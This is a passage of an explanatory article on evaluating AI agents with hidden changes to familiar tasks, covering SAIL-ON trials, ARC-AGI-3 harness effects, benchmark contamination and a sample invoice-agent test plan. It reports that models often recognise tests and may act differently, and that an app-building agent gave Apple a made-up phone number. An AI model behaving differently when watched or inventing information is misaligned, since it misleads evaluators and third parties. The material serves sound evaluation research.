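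Human players can show that a change is solvable, and they are unlikely to share a program's blind spots. But they bring a lifetime of experience with gravity and moving objects, they can't aim as precisely as software, and they can't forget on demand what they learned in the previous trial. The *NovPhy* experiment took roughly 20 to 24 hours of playing time for about a dozen attempts at each combination. A long game like Monopoly would take much longer.

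Each option measures something different, so evaluators learn most by using all three. If the baseline's performance drops sharply, the panel's results vary widely, and people recover quickly, the change is a good test of adaptation. If people and every agent fail, the evaluators should check whether the task can still be done.

### Whether difficulty can be known in advance

Holder and colleagues conclude from the program that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, because no known set of variables determines it. They add that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities. They still think it is worth looking for features of domains and novelties that make adaptation harder or require a more complex agent.

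The public evidence supports them on both points. The complexity measures hardly changed when a change in gravity halved an agent's performance, and every program failed on the Angry Birds change that people found easiest.

The difficulty of some novelties can be predicted. For example, an evaluator can calculate that a slightly loaded die will take well over a thousand rolls to detect. Difficulty is much easier to predict when the evaluator knows what the agent assumes. The Angry Birds agents aimed with a tool built for a slingshot on the left, and anyone who knew this could have predicted that moving the slingshot would defeat them.

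In a blind evaluation, however, the evaluators are not supposed to use that knowledge. This separation protects the test but makes difficulty harder to forecast. Evaluators can avoid this conflict by calibrating on agents outside the test, which they can examine as closely as they like without revealing the changes.

### Reporting results without a common scale

Evaluators who cannot put all novelties on one difficulty scale can still make their results interpretable by reporting measurements for each novelty instead of calling it "hard." For example, they might report that the baseline agent's success rate fell from 60 to 20 percent, that outside agents' rates ended between 25 and 55 percent, and that people's ended at 58 percent. They should report detection separately, since a change may be hard to notice but easy to handle.

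They should also compare agents only on novelties that both faced, and avoid ranking them by a pooled average, because a single novelty can reverse the order. In *NovPhy*, the first of two adaptive agents passed 43.8 percent of levels averaged over all eight novelties, and the second passed 44.5 percent. Without the "goals" novelty, the first would lead by 43.6 to 43.1 percent. On individual novelties, the first agent did better on four, the second did better on three, and both scored zero on the moved slingshot.

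## Using hidden changes to test agents built on language models

SAIL-ON's evaluators could reset an agent by restoring a saved copy, and could compare it with an existing program for the same game. The agents had also trained on the normal task alone. All three conditions are harder to arrange with an agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a harness, which is software that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what information the model retains. Such an agent can fill in a spreadsheet or write a program, and it probably starts out with knowledge of the rules of Monopoly and many of the ways people have altered them.

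### Unknown training data

Evaluators can't list what a language model saw in training, so they can't be sure that a change is new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes AI benchmarks, found signs of earlier exposure when it tested Google's Gemini 3 on puzzles made of colored squares. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not name the benchmark or explain which number stood for which color. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the benchmark's color code. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, treats this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of material about the benchmark, though the color names don't show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles.

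Even when the test puzzles are hidden, a developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them and train on the solutions, until little in the hidden puzzles is new. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, either incidentally or on purpose. In its newest benchmark, it deliberately made the hidden tasks unlike the public ones.

Evaluators can also randomize the details of a change. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives 28 software tools random names, such as "fn_3d8a," at the start of every test episode. Even if a model's training data described renamed tools, it could not have included which name belongs to which tool in that episode. Before testing, evaluators can also describe the normal task to the model and have it guess what might change. If it guesses the planned change, they should choose another.

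Even then, they can claim only that the changed task differs from the one the agent was doing. Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments. Their definition therefore suits these agents better than DARPA's, which depends on what the agent already assumes.

Many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing them sends the hidden tasks to the companies that the firewall is supposed to keep out. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps two hidden sets for this reason. It uses one for models on outside servers, accepting a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other for a competition. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), competition entries run for up to nine hours on a single graphics processor with no network access. This protects the tasks but excludes models available only over the internet. Evaluators with only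 one set should treat a change as no longer hidden once they have tested such a model on it.

### Agents that recognize a test

Language models often detect that they are being tested, and some then behave differently. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call hiding a test from the most advanced models "increasingly a lost cause" in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*. They had an agent build and publish a phone app, and told it that they were evaluating it. They argue that completing a task shows that an agent can do it, whether or not the agent knew about the test.

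This argument holds for recovery after a change but not for detection. An agent that expects a trick may check things it would normally ignore, and so notice changes it would otherwise miss. Knowing about the test may also affect its behavior in other ways. The app-building agent gave Apple a made-up phone number, and Kapoor and colleagues think it may have done so because it knew it was being tested.

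Evaluators can limit this problem by giving the agent the same neutral briefing in every trial and by running many no-change trials, where an overly suspicious agent will raise false alarms. They should also avoid hinting that something may have changed. SAIL-ON's agents reported a probability of change after every instance, but a language model may take a request for that probability as a hint. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) question their agents during the test, then remove the questions and answers from what the agents can see.

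### Clearing what an agent has stored

A language model usually does not change during a test, so what the agent learns is stored in its conversation history, notes, files and browser data, some of which may be on the developer's servers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when a harness passes the ID of the previous response to OpenAI's API, the model automatically gets access to its earlier reasoning. If an evaluator erases the agent's computer between trials but reuses an ID, information from one trial could carry over to the next.

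A safe reset between trials restores the whole computer from a saved image and opens new accounts and a new conversation. To check that the reset worked, evaluators can plant a random phrase in the agent's notes during one trial and ask for the phrase in the next. They should also record the exact model version, since the developer might update the model partway through the evaluation.

The saved image should sometimes include memory from earlier work. An assistant that has worked for someone for months will have notes on how the office software behaves, and those notes become wrong when the software changes. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) identifies this situation as untested. Evaluators can create it by restoring the same realistic set of notes before every trial.

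### Finding a baseline

*NovelGym* recommends comparing an agent with others of similar ability that lack its methods for handling novelty. Usually no older program can do everything a general office agent does, so the easiest way to get a comparison agent is to take the same agent and disable its memory or its means of adapting.

Toh and colleagues similarly ran four models with and without an added memory, in which the agent recorded what it had learned about each tool. When tools' names were swapped during the test, the memory raised the share of episodes completed by 14 percentage points on average. But it also raised the share by 8 points without swaps, so only about 6 points can be attributed to coping with the change. That estimate is uncertain, because each result comes from 20 episodes and two of the models already completed every episode when no names were swapped.

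A language model also adapts to whatever is in its conversation, so switching off an added memory does not stop it from adapting. Deleting the entire history after each instance comes closer to preventing adaptation.

Two more comparisons help explain a bad result. The first runs the same agent on the same tasks with no change. *UndoBench* (2026) uses such paired runs, with 36 business workflows and 36 faults, to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover when something goes wrong. The second warns the agent, as SAIL-ON did in given detection. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), a prompt warning of possible failures raised one model's average success rate from 22 to 28 percent and two others' by only one or two points. That prompt did not show when a failure had occurred, so it was a weaker aid than SAIL-ON's signal.

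### Tasks that are new from the start

Testing whether an agent can detect novelty requires changing a familiar task without warning, because an agent that starts an unfamiliar task already has the information that there is something to learn. When a familiar task changes, the agent has a method that has worked so far and may have no apparent reason to change it.

The ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests how well an agent learns an unfamiliar task. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares. The agent gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. The benchmark has 25 public games and two hidden sets of 55 games each. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two of them completed.

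The foundation scores each level by dividing the number of actions a strong human player took by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. A total of 60 percent therefore does not mean that the agent completed 60 percent of the games.

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent on the hidden games used to test models that run on outside servers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that a later model scored 62.7 percent on the same games with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's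 internal reasoning between actions and summarize the conversation when it gets long.

The model's developer also lets users choose how much reasoning it does before it answers. The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
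| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already studied the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra showed an even larger gap.

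The foundation had originally described its official tests as using no harness, but some software still had to control what the model could remember, and this mattered more than how much the model reasoned. SAIL-ON's evaluators did not face this problem because each agent team submitted a complete agent, whereas evaluators of a language model have to define the system under test themselves. At a minimum, they should specify the model version, harness, reasoning effort, memory, tools and spending limit before the first trial.

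A common harness is better for comparing models under identical conditions, while the developer's own features give a better idea of how the model will perform in a product. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored at most 62.7 percent.

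A harness can also contain human knowledge of the test. Researchers built one after studying three of the public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of another game from 0 to 97.1 percent, but the model still scored 0 on a different game. Evaluators should therefore keep the harness's builders on the agent team's side of the firewall.

### Changes in the middle of a familiar task

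*AdaExploreBench* is the recent test most like a SAIL-ON trial. In each of its 256 episodes, the agent takes a role in finance, health care, cybersecurity or manufacturing. It receives cases in small batches and chooses one of four actions for each case, from mild to drastic. A hidden rule determines which action is best. Between batches, the agent can make up cases to see how well each action would work.

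At some point the rule changes without notice. One factor stops mattering, another starts to matter, and a third reverses its effect. In a hypothetical security episode, failed logins might stop mattering, large downloads might start to matter, and an old account might become a sign of risk instead of safety.

Wang and colleagues scored eight models on a scale where random choices get 0 and perfect choices get 100. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67. For the six models that were doing clearly better than chance, scores fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after the rule changed. In the last two batches, these models still scored 6.9 to 19.2 points lower than before the change. In separate runs where the rule never changed, the average score over whole episodes was 6.2 points higher.

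The test measures recovery well but detection only indirectly. Each agent fills in a questionnaire about the rule just before the change and another at the end. Wang and colleagues use the differences between its answers to infer which changes it recognized. The best model had an F1 of 0.64. In 36 percent of the episodes that qualified for the comparison, the two sets of answers were identical, which is good evidence that the agent missed the change. Differences are harder to interpret, because an agent that had learned more about the original rule would also give new answers. Giving both questionnaires in the no-change runs would show how often this happens, but agents in those runs fill in only the final one.

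In *ScrambleToolBench*, the agent performs five tasks in a row with its 28 renamed tools. After each task, seven of the names move to different tools without notice. Toh and colleagues report that average completion fell from 93 percent under ordinary conditions to 3 percent under the hardest. Most of this drop came from replacing the tools' normal names with random ones, which lowered the average to 32 percent before any names had moved. Moving the names lowered it further, to 23 percent. The hardest conditions also included random failures and tight limits on the number of actions. Several models already scored zero before the names moved, so the 9-point drop may understate how disruptive the moves were.

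Counting actions can show a difficulty that completion rates don't. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 episodes whether or not the names moved, but it averaged 194 actions when they moved, compared with 116 when they didn't.

By the test's calculation, an efficient agent should need about four extra actions on average to recover from each change. The seven names move in a cycle, so an agent with a complete record of the old names can follow the cycle to find a missing tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro took roughly 18 extra actions per change in the episodes it completed. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the calculation assumes that the agent has already identified every tool, which takes about 47 actions.

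Another version of the test makes 15 percent of valid actions fail with a timeout message. The sensible response is to try again, and an agent that gives up on the tool has mistaken a random failure for a change in the tool. After a timeout, Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated the action 72 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS 20B never did.

| Measure | *AdaExploreBench* | *ScrambleToolBench* |
|---|---|---|
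| Detection | Inferred from two questionnaires | Not measured directly |
| False alarms | Not measured | Suggested by reactions to random timeouts |
| Delay | Not measured | Suggested by the number of calls to outdated names |
| Recovery | Scores after the change | Tasks completed and actions used |

The number of outdated calls is a poor measure of delay, because an agent that gives up early makes few of them. GPT-5.4 Mini made almost none, but it failed every episode in which the names moved.

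### A few long tasks in the real world

Kapoor and colleagues use "open-world" differently from SAIL-ON. They apply it to evaluations that consist of a small number of long, realistic tasks, usually outside a controlled environment. People judge the agent's performance mainly by studying records of what it did. The evaluators may help the agent past obstacles, and they don't have to introduce a change.

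In the app test, the agent wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The evaluators intervened five times. They considered only one intervention avoidable, which they made because the agent could not find login details they had already given it. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and the agent spent most of the rest checking whether Apple had responded.

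A test like this can expose problems that no novelty designer thought to plan for, such as the lost login details and the invented phone number. The agent also found a way to cut the cost of its checks from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked, which a test with a fixed list of scores could easily have missed. Real platforms also impose requirements that are hard to reproduce in a simulation.

A single run, however, supports few general conclusions. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that luck may affect the result more than the difference between two agents does, so their method cannot rank agents. Evaluators also cannot calculate a detection delay without a known switch point, or estimate a false-alarm rate without repeated normal runs. Reading the records takes time and expertise, and reviewers may still overlook something important.

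Hidden-change trials provide those measurements, but evaluators have to build a resettable environment and repeat the task many times. They also learn only about the changes they thought of. The two methods work well in sequence. After the app test, for instance, evaluators could build a trial that moves login details to a new location at a random point, then measure how often agents cope.

Neither method fully meets the standard that Kejriwal and colleagues set. They require an antifragile system to detect, characterize and adapt to unexpected changes in the structure of its environment, and to get better at this with experience. A single real-world task has no known change, so evaluators cannot check whether the agent detected one. A SAIL-ON trial has a known change, but the reset that follows prevents evaluators from seeing whether the agent copes better next time. Testing for improvement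 requires several changes in one trial. *ScrambleToolBench* has four changes per episode, all following the same pattern, and Toh and colleagues found that agents generally did not learn to exploit that pattern.

### A test plan for an office agent

In this hypothetical test, an agent processes supplier invoices for a company with 24 departments. For each invoice, it reads an email, enters the amount and a two-digit department code in a payment form, and files the document. Each invoice is one instance. The agent succeeds if it uses at most 40 actions and the final entry is correct.

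The hidden change is that the finance office renumbers the departments at the switch point, so every code now belongs to a different department. A random seed determines the new codes. The form still accepts the old codes, but after the agent saves an entry, it displays the name of the department it will charge. The new codes are on the company's internal website, but the agent's notes, which the evaluators restore before every trial, still list the old ones.

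The form gives no error message because that would make the change too easy to notice. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan in which agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors. The displayed name is still necessary because the agent needs some way to detect the change. By contrast, one shopping test in *GLOVE* (2026) changes the meaning of "warm color" from yellow to red, and an agent can discover this only from its score, which a real online store would not provide.

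Each trial has 10 to 29 invoices before the switch point and 20 after it. The evaluators use each of the 20 possible switch points equally often.

| Run | Trials | Invoices | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes change without notice | 40 | 1,580 | Measure detection, delay and recovery |
| Same invoices, codes never change | 40 | 1,580 | Measure false alarms and normal performance |
| Form changes color and layout, codes stay the same | 20 | 790 | Measure false alarms after harmless changes |
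| Codes change, and the agent learns when but not what | 40 | 1,580 | Measure the cost of having to notice |
| Codes change, and the agent loses its history and new notes after every invoice | 40 | 1,580 | Provide a baseline |

The harmless changes follow an idea from *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), which tests software for detecting when an agent's stored procedures are out of date. The test includes altered text and values that do not affect the procedure, because a monitor that reacts to every difference would be useless.

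The runs total 7,110 invoices and would cost about $3,600 at a hypothetical 50 cents per invoice. Before starting, the evaluators do a few practice runs with a different change, to find faults in the setup without revealing the real one. They also have a person complete the changed task to confirm that it is possible.

After each invoice, software copies the agent, asks the copy how likely it is that the company's procedures have changed, and deletes the copy, so the original agent never sees the question. The first probability above 0.5 counts as a report of change. The evaluators calculate the share of correctly detected trials, the false-alarm rate per invoice and the median delay. They also record when the agent tells its supervisor about the problem without prompting, and how many payments remain charged to the wrong department at the end.

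For task performance, they compare success rates over the last five invoices. They use differences in percentage points instead of ratios, in case the baseline scores zero. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Run | Before the change | Last five invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Without notice | 95% | 80% |
| Codes never change | 95% | 95% |
| Told when | 95% | 90% |
| History deleted | 85% | 35% |

At the end of the trial, the agent still scores 15 points lower because of the change. It loses ten of those points because it has to notice the change, and the other five even when it knows that something has changed. The agent finishes 45 points ahead of the baseline, but it was 10 points ahead before the change, so about 35 points come from remembering what it learned about the new codes.

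To find out whether the agent improves with experience, the evaluators can add a second renumbering and 20 more invoices to half of the trials without notice. This would add 400 invoices and let them compare the delays for the two changes.

**The evidence.** Before they receive the agent, the evaluators write down the change, the random seeds and the scoring rules in a file and publish its cryptographic hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit to the file would produce a different one. When they release the file after the test, anyone can confirm that they did not alter the plan after seeing the results. They also keep:

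- the names of everyone who had access to the hidden change, with dates
- the exact model version, harness, instructions, reasoning effort and memory settings
- the saved computer image and the results of the reset checks
- every message, action, screenshot and reported probability, with times
- a record of every human intervention and crash, including abandoned trials

Kapoor and colleagues released the records of their app test so that others could look for things they had missed. ARC Prize publishes its testing policy so that outsiders can audit its methods. But with the Provider Adapter, even the ARC Prize Foundation could not see the reasoning that GPT-6 Astra carried from one action to the next. If the office agent works the same way, reviewers will be able to check what it did and when, but may have to infer why.
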